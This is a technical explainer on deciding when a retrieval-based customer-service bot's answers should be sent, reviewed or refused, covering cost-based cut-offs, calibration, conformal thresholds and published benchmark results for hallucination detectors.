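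Some organisations can't estimate what a wrong answer would cost them but can say how many they would tolerate. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes the problem in terms of coverage, the share of cases that the program decides by itself, and risk, its average loss on those cases. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out the corresponding goal of getting as much coverage as possible while keeping risk under a target.

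A target of zero errors may be impractical because too many answers would have to go to people. El-Yaniv and Wiener study the favourable situation where a perfect rule exists and the program only has to learn it from examples. Even for rules as simple as a straight dividing line, they construct a case in which any program that guarantees no errors must reject everything.

### Turning a score into a probability

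Suppose the shop's check gives each draft a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a more doubtful draft (for example, 1 minus a groundedness score). A score of 0.6 doesn't mean the draft has a 60% chance of being wrong. Sinha (2025) warns in *The Semantic Illusion* that a threshold of 0.5 might catch 90% of the errors in one dataset and 60% in another.

A model's stated confidence in its own work can be even less informative. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems answer 750 audit questions about hospital records and state their confidence in each answer. Google's Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of the cases. On the half of the cases that the team used to set thresholds, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the right verdict 70.9% of the time overall, and only 74.5% of the time among the answers it was most confident about.

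Calibration fixes the scale by comparing scores with what people found. The shop labels a random sample of past drafts as right or wrong, groups them by score and works out the share that were wrong in each group. With 2,000 invented drafts, the result might look like this:

| Score | Drafts | Wrong | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,400 | 14 | 1% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 150 | 18 | 12% |
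| 0.8 to 1 | 50 | 20 | 40% |

In this example, a score of 0.6 means a p of about 12%. With perfect reviewers, the shop should review every draft scoring 0.5 or higher. That conclusion is less secure if reviewers catch half the errors, because 18 errors in 150 drafts are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 8% and 18%, and the 10% cut-off falls inside that range. Labelling more drafts in the band around 0.6 would help more than labelling another thousand with scores near zero.

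*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The 2020 paper on cost-sensitive classification gives a good partial answer, which is that the decision depends only on which side of the cut-off p lies. Estimating p at 40% when it should have been 55% doesn't change the decision if both values are on the same side, but errors near the cut-off can.

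The labels should record whether an answer was wrong, because an answer can be grounded in the passages and still be wrong. Answer E accurately copies an expired policy, and it gets a low score because the passages support it. If staff label only groundedness, E counts as a success and the estimated p for low scores is too small. Labelling against the current policy corrects the estimate, but staff still can't use the score to distinguish E from correct answers with similar scores.

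If reviewers' wages change, the shop can reuse the sample it has already scored and labelled to choose a new threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, describes a curve that plots accuracy against the share of cases rejected. With that curve, the shop can find the best threshold for the new review cost with almost no work.

### How many flags a reviewer gets

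A check with high recall and a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because grounded answers far outnumber ungrounded ones. Suppose the shop sends 10,000 answers a month, 5% of them ungrounded, and the check has a recall of 86% and a false positive rate of 10%. It would flag 430 ungrounded answers and 950 grounded ones.

| | Ungrounded | Grounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
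| Flagged | 430 | 950 | 1,380 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 8,550 | 8,620 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 430 of the 1,380 flagged answers are ungrounded, a precision of 31%. Another 70 ungrounded answers go out unflagged.

The check is still well worth having. If every ungrounded answer is wrong and reviewers catch every error, reviewing the flagged answers costs €5,520 and prevents €34,400 of harm. Reviewing all 10,000 answers would cost €40,000 and prevent €40,000 of harm, because the average p equals the 5% cut-off.

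The rate of bad answers matters as much as the quality of the check. If the shop improves its model until only 1% of answers are ungrounded, the same check flags 86 bad answers and 990 good ones, so precision falls to 8%. That is still above the cut-off for perfect reviewers but below the 10% cut-off for reviewers who catch half the errors. With reviewers like these, the flags would on average no longer be worth reading, and the shop would have to raise its threshold.

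If reviewers can handle only 500 answers a month and take flags in the order they arrive, they will see about 156 of the ungrounded answers. If the service sends the other 880 flagged answers unread, another 274 ungrounded ones go out. Together with the 70 that the check missed, 344 wrong answers reach customers. If the service refuses to answer in those 880 cases, only the 70 reach customers, but about 606 customers whose drafts were fine get no answer.

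Reviewing the 500 highest-scoring drafts is better than either, provided the score ranks drafts well. With a perfect ranking, reviewers would see all 430 errors, while a useless ranking would do no better than reviewing drafts in order of arrival. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* includes limits on the share of rejected cases in its method, which suits a fixed team better than a cut-off based only on costs. The cost rule is still useful for deciding whether the team is big enough. A randomly chosen flag has a 31% chance of being a real error, so an extra review costs €4 and prevents about €25 of harm, or about €12 if h is 0.5. The shop should therefore hire more reviewers.

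Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the data-labelling company Scale AI, show how much the ranking can matter. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on the hospital audits, at 72.5% and 72.8%. Showing that at least 76% of final verdicts would be right required people to review 29.6% of the cases for Claude and 39.2% for GPT-5.4. The difference arose mostly because Claude's stated confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones more sharply. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, which left few places to put a threshold, and the selection procedure could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

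Their formula for the share of final answers that are right is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × r

where c is the share of answers that the service sends without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and r is the accuracy of the rest after review. For the shop, c is 0.862 and a is 0.992. If reviewers catch half the ungrounded answers among the flags, 1,165 of the 1,380 are right afterwards, so r is 0.844 and R is about 97.2%. It would be 95% with no review at all and 99.3% with perfect reviewers.

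Chatrath and colleagues assumed an r of 0.9 instead of observing any reviewers, so their review percentages depend on that assumption. Their test procedure is sounder. They chose each threshold on half of the cases, then tested the same threshold on the other half, passing it only if they could be 95% confident that the target would hold. When they aimed exactly at the target on the first half, only 46% of thresholds passed on the second. Aiming five percentage points higher raised this to 95%.

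### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on misses, and it doesn't need probabilities. Sinha applies it to grounding checks. The shop collects n answers that people have confirmed as ungrounded, runs the check on them and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. It picks the share of ungrounded answers it is willing to miss, α, and computes

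k = (n + 1) × α, rounded down

The threshold is the k-th smallest score, and the service flags any answer that scores at or above it. With 599 ungrounded answers and an α of 5%, k is 600 × 0.05 = 30.

If nothing distinguishes a new ungrounded answer from the 599 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 600 places in the ranking. The check misses the new answer only if it scores below the 30th-lowest old score, which puts it in one of the lowest 30 places. The chance of that is 30/600, or 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores or the quality of the check.

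Sinha's formula rounds k up, which can raise the allowed miss rate slightly above the promised limit, α. With 595 ungrounded answers and α = 5%, (n + 1) × α is 29.8. Rounding up to 30 allows a miss rate of 30/596 = 5.03%, while rounding down to 29 keeps it at 4.87%.

A 5% limit requires at least 19 ungrounded answers, because with fewer, k is zero and the service has to flag everything. Nineteen is still a poor basis for a threshold, because the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the shop might have drawn. One in twenty sets of 19 gives a threshold that misses more than 14% of ungrounded answers. With 599 ungrounded answers, the miss rate will usually be between about 3% and 7%. But if only one answer in twenty is ungrounded, someone has to label roughly 12,000 answers to find 599.

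Collecting ungrounded answers that the check has already flagged takes less work, but it ruins the calibration because the set will be missing the errors with the lowest scores. Invented errors are also risky unless they resemble the model's own.

The guarantee limits only how many false answers the check fails to flag. A check that flags every answer satisfies it but is useless. In one of Sinha's tests, on answers written by ChatGPT, a combination of similarity and entailment scores caught 94.5% of the false answers, against a target of 95%, but also flagged every correct answer.

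*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) instead calibrates the threshold on answers without hallucinations. This limits false alarms but not misses. Such answers are also much easier to collect than hallucinated ones. A shop with 500 reviews a month might prefer this version because it can estimate in advance how many good answers will end up in the queue. If good and bad answers get similar scores, no threshold can keep both false alarms and misses low.

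### When new answers stop resembling the old ones

The proof assumes that a new ungrounded answer is just like the ones in the calibration set. Almost any kind of drift can undermine this assumption.

A change in what customers ask about can raise the miss rate even when the model, the check and the documents stay the same. Suppose the shop's threshold misses 2% of the errors about returns and 20% of the errors about warranties. If five in six errors concern returns, the overall miss rate is 5%, as promised. If warranty questions then increase after Christmas until they account for half the errors, the miss rate rises to 11%.

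*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a second classifier that estimates which topic each new case belongs to. When software sets the threshold, it gives more weight to calibration scores from the likelier topics. With a perfect topic classifier the guarantee holds again, and the paper proves similar results under weaker conditions. In tests on short factual questions, the share of false answers that the method caught stayed much closer to the target as the mix of questions changed. The method can only reweight topics that the shop has already labelled, so it would offer no protection in the first month of selling electric scooters.

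Changing a model's technical settings after calibration can make the calibration much less reliable. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions. They used conformal calibration, which produces a short list of options that should include the right one at least 90% of the time, and changed only the temperature and the precision with which the computer stores the model's numbers. In one comparison, the list contained the right option 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used during calibration. When they didn't match, the average was 63.9% and the worst case was 50.8%.

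Other combinations of settings did far less damage, and some made the lists more cautious than necessary. The experiment tested models scoring their own options, so the numbers won't transfer to a grounding check. However, the same mechanism applies to an LLM judge whose provider changes how it runs the model. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every setting that might occur and keeping the most cautious threshold. For the shop, this would be the lowest threshold, which would flag more answers.

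*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested calibration with questions from a different source than the later ones. When a small Llama model did the scoring, the guarantee often failed on all three datasets. Entailment-based scores had seemed robust to this change with a Qwen model, but they got worse with Llama. A team therefore can't assume that a type of score will be robust with its own model because it was robust with another.

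A sensible policy is to recalibrate the threshold whenever the model, the judge or the document collection changes, and to keep labelling a small random sample of answers between recalibrations. The sample needs to include answers that passed the check, because otherwise nobody would notice if the miss rate doubled.

### Checks that miss the same answers

Adding a second check helps only if it catches wrong answers that the first one misses. If two checks each miss 10% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both, by the multiplication rule that Răduță and colleagues rely on. If both checks miss the same answers, 10% still get through.

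Real checks are in between. For two checks that each miss 10%, the share that both miss is

1% + ρ × 9%

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine LLM judges from seven model families. Each judge decided whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared the results with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when the judges agreed unanimously they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent judges with the formula

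9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

so nine judges carry about as much information as two independent ones. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%.

People disagreed moderately or a lot on two thirds of Kohli's items, so some of the shared errors may reflect doubtful labels. But variation in difficulty explained only a small part of the result, and newer work has similar findings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Upgrading both checks to better models could therefore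 make their errors overlap more.

If the shop's two checks had misses as strongly correlated as the errors in these studies, 2.9% of bad answers would get past both at a correlation of 0.21, and 4.5% at 0.39. Both figures are well below the 10% that get past a single check, but they are about three to four and a half times the 1% expected if the misses were independent.

Pairing an LLM judge with exact matching, as Răduță and colleagues do, should reduce the overlap in errors. But checkers with different designs may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with two cheaper products built for grading and found that both kinds tended to make errors on the same cases. Sending cases from one kind to the other brought only small gains.

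The shop's worst case is answer E, because every grounding check compares it with the same expired passage. If a tenth of the shop's wrong answers come from expired passages, at least a tenth will get through, however many grounding checks the shop adds. A layer that uses other information, such as the document's expiry date or Breeden's list of assertions about the current policy, could catch these answers.

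A team can measure how much its two checks overlap in what they miss by running both on the same labelled errors and counting the ones that neither flags. Among 600 errors, two checks that each miss 10% would both miss about 6 if their misses were independent, and 60 if they missed exactly the same errors.

More layers also mean more false alarms. If either of two independent checks can stop an answer, and each wrongly flags 10% of good answers, together they wrongly flag 19%. For the shop, that is 1,805 good answers a month, nearly twice as many as with one check and far more than its reviewers can read.

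### What to do with a doubtful draft

Sending a draft to a person is only one option, and the cost rule extends to the others. Suppose a refusal costs the shop €20, because the customer has to phone or gives up, and reviewers catch half the errors. The average costs are then as follows:

| Chance that the draft is wrong | Send it | Have a person review it | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | €2.40 | €5.20 | €20 |
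| 20% | €16 | €12 | €20 |
| 60% | €48 | €28 | €20 |

Sending the answer is cheapest when the chance of error is below 10%, review is cheapest between 10% and 40%, and refusal is cheapest above that. If reviewers caught every error, a review would always cost €4 and the shop would never need to refuse. Răduță and colleagues think a declined answer is almost always cheaper than a confident wrong one in a regulated business. That may well be true of an insurance claim, but a refusal would exasperate customers who only want to know the opening hours.

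Retrying is easy and often the first thing to try, but repeated retries can end up selecting a wrong answer that the check misses. Suppose the documents don't contain the answer to a question and the model invents one each time. The check catches 86% of such drafts, so a single draft has a 14% chance of passing. If the check's errors are independent across drafts, the chance that at least one of three drafts passes is 1 − 0.86³, or 36%. One retry with newly retrieved passages is safer than several with the old ones.

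Retries are also harder to test. Chatrath and colleagues note that a team can compare many thresholds on one set of saved answers if the only decision is whether to accept or escalate a finished answer. If an intervention changes what the system does next, as a retry does, the team has to run or at least simulate it to learn its effect.

The service can instead remove the doubtful claims and send what is left. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses conformal calibration to decide which claims to cut when a question needs information from several documents. It counts a shortened answer as a success only if no unsupported claim remains, and it aims for success rates between 80% and 95%. Its main experiments used only 30 calibration examples at a time. With so few examples, the threshold for the 95% target depends on the single most extreme one,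 so the stricter settings are the least certain.

This works well for answer D, which is correct once the sentence about free postage is gone. But if the check wrongly flags the second sentence of answer A and the filter deletes it, the customer receives answer C, which lacks the rule on opened items. Answer C would pass a second grounding check because all its claims have support. The shop could guard against this by marking some sentences as inseparable, or by escalating whenever the filter removes a condition.

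When an answer is escalated, the reviewer can receive the model's draft to approve or correct, or only the customer's question. Answering from scratch takes longer, but the reviewer doesn't start from a fluent draft that may be wrong. The shop should estimate the cost of review and the share of errors caught separately for each option, and account for the effect of making customers wait.

### Stricter thresholds for riskier topics

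Nothing in the cost rule requires the same threshold everywhere. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost of a rejection as c(x), a quantity that can differ from case to case, and the cost of an error can vary in the same way. With perfect reviewers at €4 each, the shop's cut-offs might be:

- 40% for opening hours, where a mistake costs €10
- 5% for returns, where it costs €80
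- 0.2% for an overheating battery, where it costs €2,000

In the base-rate example, about 0.8% of the answers that the check didn't flag were ungrounded. That is far below the cut-off for returns but four times the cut-off for batteries, so if the same rate applies to battery questions, the shop should have a person read every answer to them. To show that answers in some score range are safe enough to skip, the shop would need about 1,500 labelled battery answers in that range with no errors. AWS's advice to set a higher grounding threshold for financial services follows the same logic, but for the most dangerous topics, reviewing every answer is better than relying on any threshold.

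Separate thresholds also divide the labelled data. Six hundred known errors are plenty for one threshold, but split evenly across twenty topics they leave only 30 for each, so it makes sense to use a few broad risk groups. The service then has to assign each question to a group. A customer who writes "Can I return these headphones? They get hot when I charge them" has asked about both returns and batteries, and the battery rule should apply.

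## Tests of detectors against human-labelled answers

The shop's imaginary check catches 86% of ungrounded answers and wrongly flags 10% of grounded ones. Researchers measure these two rates for a real check by running it on answers that people have already labelled and counting how often it agrees with the labels. The results range from no better than guessing to very good, even for one well-known checker, and much of that spread comes from how the tests are designed.

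### What RAGTruth contains

Many recent tests use RAGTruth, the dataset used to train LettuceDetect. Each item has a source text, a request and a model's response. Human annotators marked every span of the response that conflicts with the source or has no basis in it. Tests of whole answers usually reduce these marks to a single label, so a response with one unsupported phrase gets the same "ungrounded" label as one that is wrong throughout.

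The test portion has 2,700 responses, according to Rathmayr and colleagues. A third answer questions, a third summarise a text, and a third turn a structured record, such as a restaurant's details, into prose (a task called data-to-text). Six models each wrote 450 responses from the same sources and requests: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral-7B-Instruct and three sizes of Llama 2.

Of the 2,700 responses, 34.9% are ungrounded. The rate ranges from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral across models, and from 17.8% to 64.3% across tasks. All six models date from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current model departs from its source. A current model's errors are probably rarer and may be harder to spot. RAGTruth can help compare checks, but a check's score on it may not hold for answers from a 2026 model.

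RAGTruth's annotators judged each response only against the text that came with it, so a check could get a perfect score on RAGTruth and still approve answers C and E.

### How well checks rank answers

Researchers often summarise a check with a number called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Take every possible pair of one ungrounded and one grounded answer, and count the pairs in which the check gives the ungrounded answer the higher doubt score:

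AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose a check gives B a doubt score of 0.9, D 0.4, and C and E 0.1 each. A gets 0.5 because its rewording wrongly raises the score. Of the six pairs, only D and A are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6 = 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing methods whose scores have different scales.

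All the methods in this table ranked the same 2,700 RAGTruth responses. Răduță and colleagues tested the matching method and the two commercial judges; Rathmayr and colleagues tested the others.

| Method | AUROC | Trained on RAGTruth's training responses |
|---|---|---|
| Matching values to the source (from HALO) | 0.640 | No, apart from its threshold |
| Qwen2.5 3B as a judge | 0.661 | No |
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | No |
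| GPT-5.4-mini as a judge | 0.843 | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | 0.846 | No |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 0.864 | Yes |
| Probe reading Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | Yes |
| LettuceDetect and the probe combined | 0.924 | Yes |

The bottom three methods have an advantage because they were trained on responses from the same six models, with labels that followed the same conventions. The commercial judges had no such training, but RAGTruth is public, so its text may have been in their training data. Rathmayr and colleagues also tested their probes on HaluEval, another collection of true and false answers, without retraining them. AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, depending on the observer model, but only 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries.

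LLM judges vary widely in quality. The four small open models that Rathmayr and colleagues tried as judges had AUROCs from 0.418 to 0.728. One did worse than chance, possibly because the study used a single untuned prompt. The two commercial judges did much better, and their scores were almost equal. If a company replaces its judge with a cheaper model, the old test results may not apply.

Mixing all the responses together also makes the task easier. Mistral's responses are ungrounded six times as often as GPT-4's, so a check can order many pairs correctly by detecting differences between the two models' writing. When Rathmayr and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each model and averaged the results, their best figure fell from 0.924 to 0.896. Length is another shortcut, since ranking the responses by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664, about the same as MiniCheck's.

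The results on GPT-4's responses are probably the most relevant to an organisation using a modern model. LettuceDetect's AUROC was 0.767 on GPT-4 and 0.731 on GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 0.820 to 0.885 on the four weaker models. The combined method did better on GPT-4, at 0.872, but only 42 of GPT-4's 450 responses were ungrounded, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.807 to 0.930. If checks continue to do worse on stronger models, their overall scores will overstate how well they work on current ones.

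### Sinha's "semantic illusion"

Sinha argues that similarity scores look good in tests only because the errors in those tests are too easy to detect. The experiments combined three scores with equal weight, for embedding similarity, entailment and the match between individual tokens. Sinha calibrated the threshold on each dataset to catch about 95% of the ungrounded answers, then counted how many grounded answers it flagged by mistake.

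| Dataset | Source of the errors | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Responses by several models | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | False answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

In the first dataset, Sinha paired each document with the answer to a different question on a related topic. This is like answering the question about returning headphones with the shop's delivery times. The doubt scores averaged 0.49 for the false answers and 0.11 for the true ones. On HaluEval, the averages were much closer, at 0.33 and 0.30. Sinha read 30 examples and classed 87% of the errors as slight rewordings or plausible inferences that changed the facts, like the 60 days in answer B.

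A check that flagged 95% of all answers at random would catch 95% of the errors and wrongly flag 95% of the grounded answers. The mixed score therefore did no better than chance on HaluEval. It may have done slightly better on RAGTruth, but the 88% figure comes from only 65 grounded answers, and its confidence interval, from 77% to 94.5%, just reaches the rate expected from chance. The WikiBio figure is even less certain, because about 92% of the 238 biographies contain errors, leaving only around 19 without any.

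This is good evidence against testing a check on crude, artificial errors. A vendor's demonstration on swapped answers shows very little about how the check would handle answer B.

Sinha goes further, concluding that the whole class of methods based on meaning and entailment fails, while a model that reasons about the facts succeeds. The results are more mixed in the second set of tests, all on HaluEval.

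| Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% |
| Cross-encoder (reads both texts together) | 94.9% | 99% |
| Attention patterns | 98.6% | 100% |
| Entailment ensemble | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 67.0% | 7% |

The judge wrongly flagged only 7% of grounded answers, by far the lowest rate in the table, but it also missed a third of the false answers. Any check can reduce its false alarms by flagging less. To account for this, Sinha estimates that the mixed score would still wrongly flag about 78% of grounded answers if its recall were also 67%. A random check with that recall would wrongly flag 67%. So the judge is much better than the mixed score on this dataset, even at the same recall.

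That 78% also contradicts the paper's closing claim that the false positive rate stays above 90% at every threshold. The abstract misidentifies the judge as GPT-4, when it was the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and an appendix gives the judge's false positive rate as 11% instead of 7%.

The entailment ensemble doesn't fit the conclusion either. It combined two entailment models and caught 93% of the false answers, but wrongly flagged 57% of the grounded ones (confidence interval 46% to 68%). A shop couldn't use a check that stops more than half of its good answers, but the ensemble clearly did better than chance. The single entailment model in the mixed score wrongly flagged every grounded answer, so the choice of entailment model evidently matters a great deal. Sinha didn't measure the ensemble at 67% recall or the judge at 93%, and one of those figures is needed to tell how far apart the two methods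 are.

Sinha attributes the failures to newer models learning from human feedback to write plausibly, which keeps their errors close to the source, and predicts that similarity scores will keep getting worse at detecting errors as models improve. The main evidence compares GPT-3's biographies with ChatGPT's answers to questions, so the task differs as well as the model. The false positive rates on RAGTruth were 86% for Llama 2, 88% for Mistral and 89% for OpenAI's models, but 65 grounded answers are too few to tell these rates apart. LettuceDetect's lower scores on the two OpenAI models fit the explanation better, but it is a span detector with its own training, so it may not have the same difficulties as an embedding.

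### Results at a fixed threshold

A live service has to pick a threshold, and a check with a decent ranking can still do badly once it has one. Răduță and colleagues tested this for the part of HALO that matches names, dates and amounts to the source. They used a small public reimplementation, not their company's product, and chose the threshold with the best F1 on RAGTruth's training responses. F1 combines precision P and recall R in one number:

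F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

On the 2,700 test responses, precision was 0.415 and recall 0.842, which gives an F1 of 0.556. These figures imply that the method flagged about 64% of the grounded responses. Flagging every response would have given a recall of 1, a precision of 0.349 and an F1 of 0.517, so the method improved F1 only slightly. Fuzzy matching and arithmetic checks added little to exact matching, which alone had an F1 of 0.551.

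Matching scored an F1 of 0.776 on data-to-text, slightly below the 0.783 that flagging every response would have scored. That baseline is high because 64.3% of the responses are ungrounded, more than in any other task. Răduță and colleagues say that matching works well on data-to-text, the task closest to the structured documents HALO is for, but their reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about nine in ten of the grounded responses. Its AUROC was also low, at 0.667 for this task and about 0.57 for the other two.

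The test doesn't rule out matching for invoices, because RAGTruth contains none. For free prose, the test supports matching only as a narrow extra rule.

A trained detector did much better on the same responses. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trained Llama 2 13B further on RAGTruth and had it judge whole responses. It flagged 916 of them, with 80.8% precision and 78.5% recall. It wrongly flagged 176 of the 1,757 grounded responses, or 10%. The shop's imaginary check has the same false positive rate and slightly higher recall, so the example is slightly optimistic but plausible.

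These figures come from the best of five training runs that differed only in their random starting point. One of the five failed, and the other four had F1 scores between 77.5 and 79.6 out of 100. One run of the smaller 7B model also failed. The four good runs of the larger model averaged about four points more than those of the smaller one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. An organisation that trains its own detector should test the exact copy it plans to use, because another training run may fail.

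The second stage of the system splits each flagged response into claims and asks a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, whether the source supports each one. This verifier ranks claims well, with an AUROC of 0.881, but at its threshold of 0.5 it had a precision of only 0.401, with a recall of 0.858. It flagged 2,584 claims, including 1,549 that the annotators had found no fault with, or 27% of all supported claims. Lowering the threshold to 0.1, so that it flagged fewer claims, raised precision only to 0.464 and reduced recall to 0.789.

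If the verifier's errors were independent, a rate of 27% per claim would lead it to wrongly flag at least one of the three claims in answer A 61% of the time. Part of this rate may come from the matching of claims to the annotators' marks, which was approximate and left out about a thousand claims. But the verifier's mistakes also caused needless edits, because the system edits whatever the verifier flags. It edited 83.5% of the 176 grounded responses that the first stage had wrongly passed on. When the system deleted the flagged claims, these responses kept about three quarters of their text.

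### When checkers disagree

Mulakkayala and colleagues also had three language models judge the 916 responses, and compared the verdicts with the human labels using Cohen's kappa. This measure corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three judges had kappas of 0.317, 0.203 and 0.029. The strictest, Google's Gemma 2 27B, accepted as grounded only 2.3% of the responses that the annotators had found to be grounded. The judges would probably have done better on ordinary responses, because the first detector had wrongly flagged every grounded response in this set. In a live service, though, a second check often gets the answers that the first one has flagged, so it could do similarly badly.

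Published results differ most for MiniCheck, the small entailment checker. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe a research assistant that a laboratory can run on its own computers. They wanted to score the assistant's answers with MiniCheck, so they first tested the checker on 120 RAGTruth responses. Its AUROC was 0.950 on question answering, but 0.708 and 0.723 on the other two tasks. Rathmayr and colleagues ran the same version of MiniCheck on the full test set and got an AUROC between 0.490 and 0.605 on each task.

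Sample size is one likely reason. If the 120 responses were divided evenly between the tasks and had RAGTruth's usual error rates, fewer than ten of the question-answering responses would have been ungrounded, and an AUROC based on so few can easily be too high. The two teams also seem to have used the model differently. Fischer and colleagues check an answer claim by claim, which is close to the task MiniCheck was trained for, while Rathmayr and colleagues appear to have used it to score whole responses. If so, splitting the answer into claims first may matter more than the choice of checker. A team considering MiniCheck should test it the way they plan to run it.

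Two checkers can give similar average results and still disagree about individual answers. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026), a small model wrote research summaries with citations, and two checkers tested whether each cited source supported its claim. An entailment model from the DeBERTa family classified 51% of the 9,226 claims as supported, and Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open classified 52% as supported.

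The two checkers gave the same verdict on 74.9% of the claims. Each judged about half the claims to be supported, so chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.749 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or about 0.50. They disagreed on roughly 2,300 claims, where a service's decision would depend on which checker it used. Chaganti didn't have people label these claims, so there is no way to tell which checker was right more often.

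Either checker would have worked for comparing two versions of the system. Chaganti's main finding, that citations have better support when the model sees more of each source, held with both. It also held when Chaganti changed the entailment threshold, although in one setting measured support fell from 69% at a threshold of 0.3 to 51% at 0.7. A report that "69% of claims have support" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the checker and threshold.

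### Similarity scores and human ratings

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, give a reason to doubt that an organisation can replace grounding checks by writing a good answer to each common question and measuring how similar the model's answers are to it. They use "drift" for any departure from an expert's reference answer. The ten systems they tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are much newer than those in RAGTruth.

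Forty-seven raters put 62 questions to each system through its public website. The questions covered reasoning, mathematics, coding, conversation, safety and professional knowledge, and each had one reference answer that experts had written and reviewed. The raters then scored every response from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it matched the reference, with the systems' names hidden. This produced 29,140 ratings, which the team converted into a deviation:

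deviation = (5 − rating) / 4

The average deviation was 47.0% for Claude, 49.4% for Gemini, and between 77.6% and 80.5% for the other eight systems. Automatic similarity scores explained only 1.8% of the variance in these ratings, and more similar responses got slightly worse ratings. Claude and ChatGPT differed by 33.5 percentage points in the human ratings but by only 1.2 points in the similarity scores. Several statistical models that combined similarity with length, shared words and other text features predicted the ratings less accurately than guessing the average rating every time.

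The average rating for eight leading systems was below 2 out of 5, which is hard to believe as a measure of quality. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct response can get a poor rating if its structure or emphasis differs from the single reference. The raters had also collected the responses themselves and may have recognised some, even though the names were hidden. If the ratings partly reflect style or familiarity, similarity scores could detect errors and still fail to predict the ratings. The safest conclusion is that similarity to a reference differs greatly from people's sense of faithfulness to it, which agrees with Sinha's results on HaluEval.

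The study provides much less evidence about RAG, because nobody gave the systems an approved source and the raters didn't check whether any passage supported the responses. Perplexity, one of the ten, searches the web by default, but the raters compared its responses with the reference, not with what it had found. An entailment model or an LLM judge checks whether the passages support an answer, not whether the answer resembles a particular text, so Answer A and a much longer, friendlier version of it could both pass.

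### Using a benchmark result in a new organisation

Customer service has features that general test sets lack. In *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024) evaluated existing methods on customer-service conversations from four large brands. They pointed out that the usual approaches ignore response times and have no way to handle small talk, questions and other text that nobody could verify. "Sorry to hear that! Do you still have the receipt?" is a good reply, but a strict grounding check might flag it because no returns policy entails it.

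Zimmerman and colleagues found that small models trained on their own new dataset outperformed the existing methods. They recommend adding a small amount of data from the organisation's own field to public datasets. Later work by Rathmayr and colleagues is consistent with this. They compared probes trained on 15,090 RAGTruth responses with probes trained on at least 100,000 answers without source texts. The smaller but better-matched RAGTruth set gave an AUROC 0.16 to 0.24 higher with all four observer models. Other differences between the probes account for some of the gap, but not all of it.

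Of the published figures, precision is the least likely to hold in a new organisation, because it changes with the share of ungrounded answers. The next table applies the recall and false positive rate of four checks from the tests above to the shop's 10,000 answers a month, 500 of which are ungrounded.

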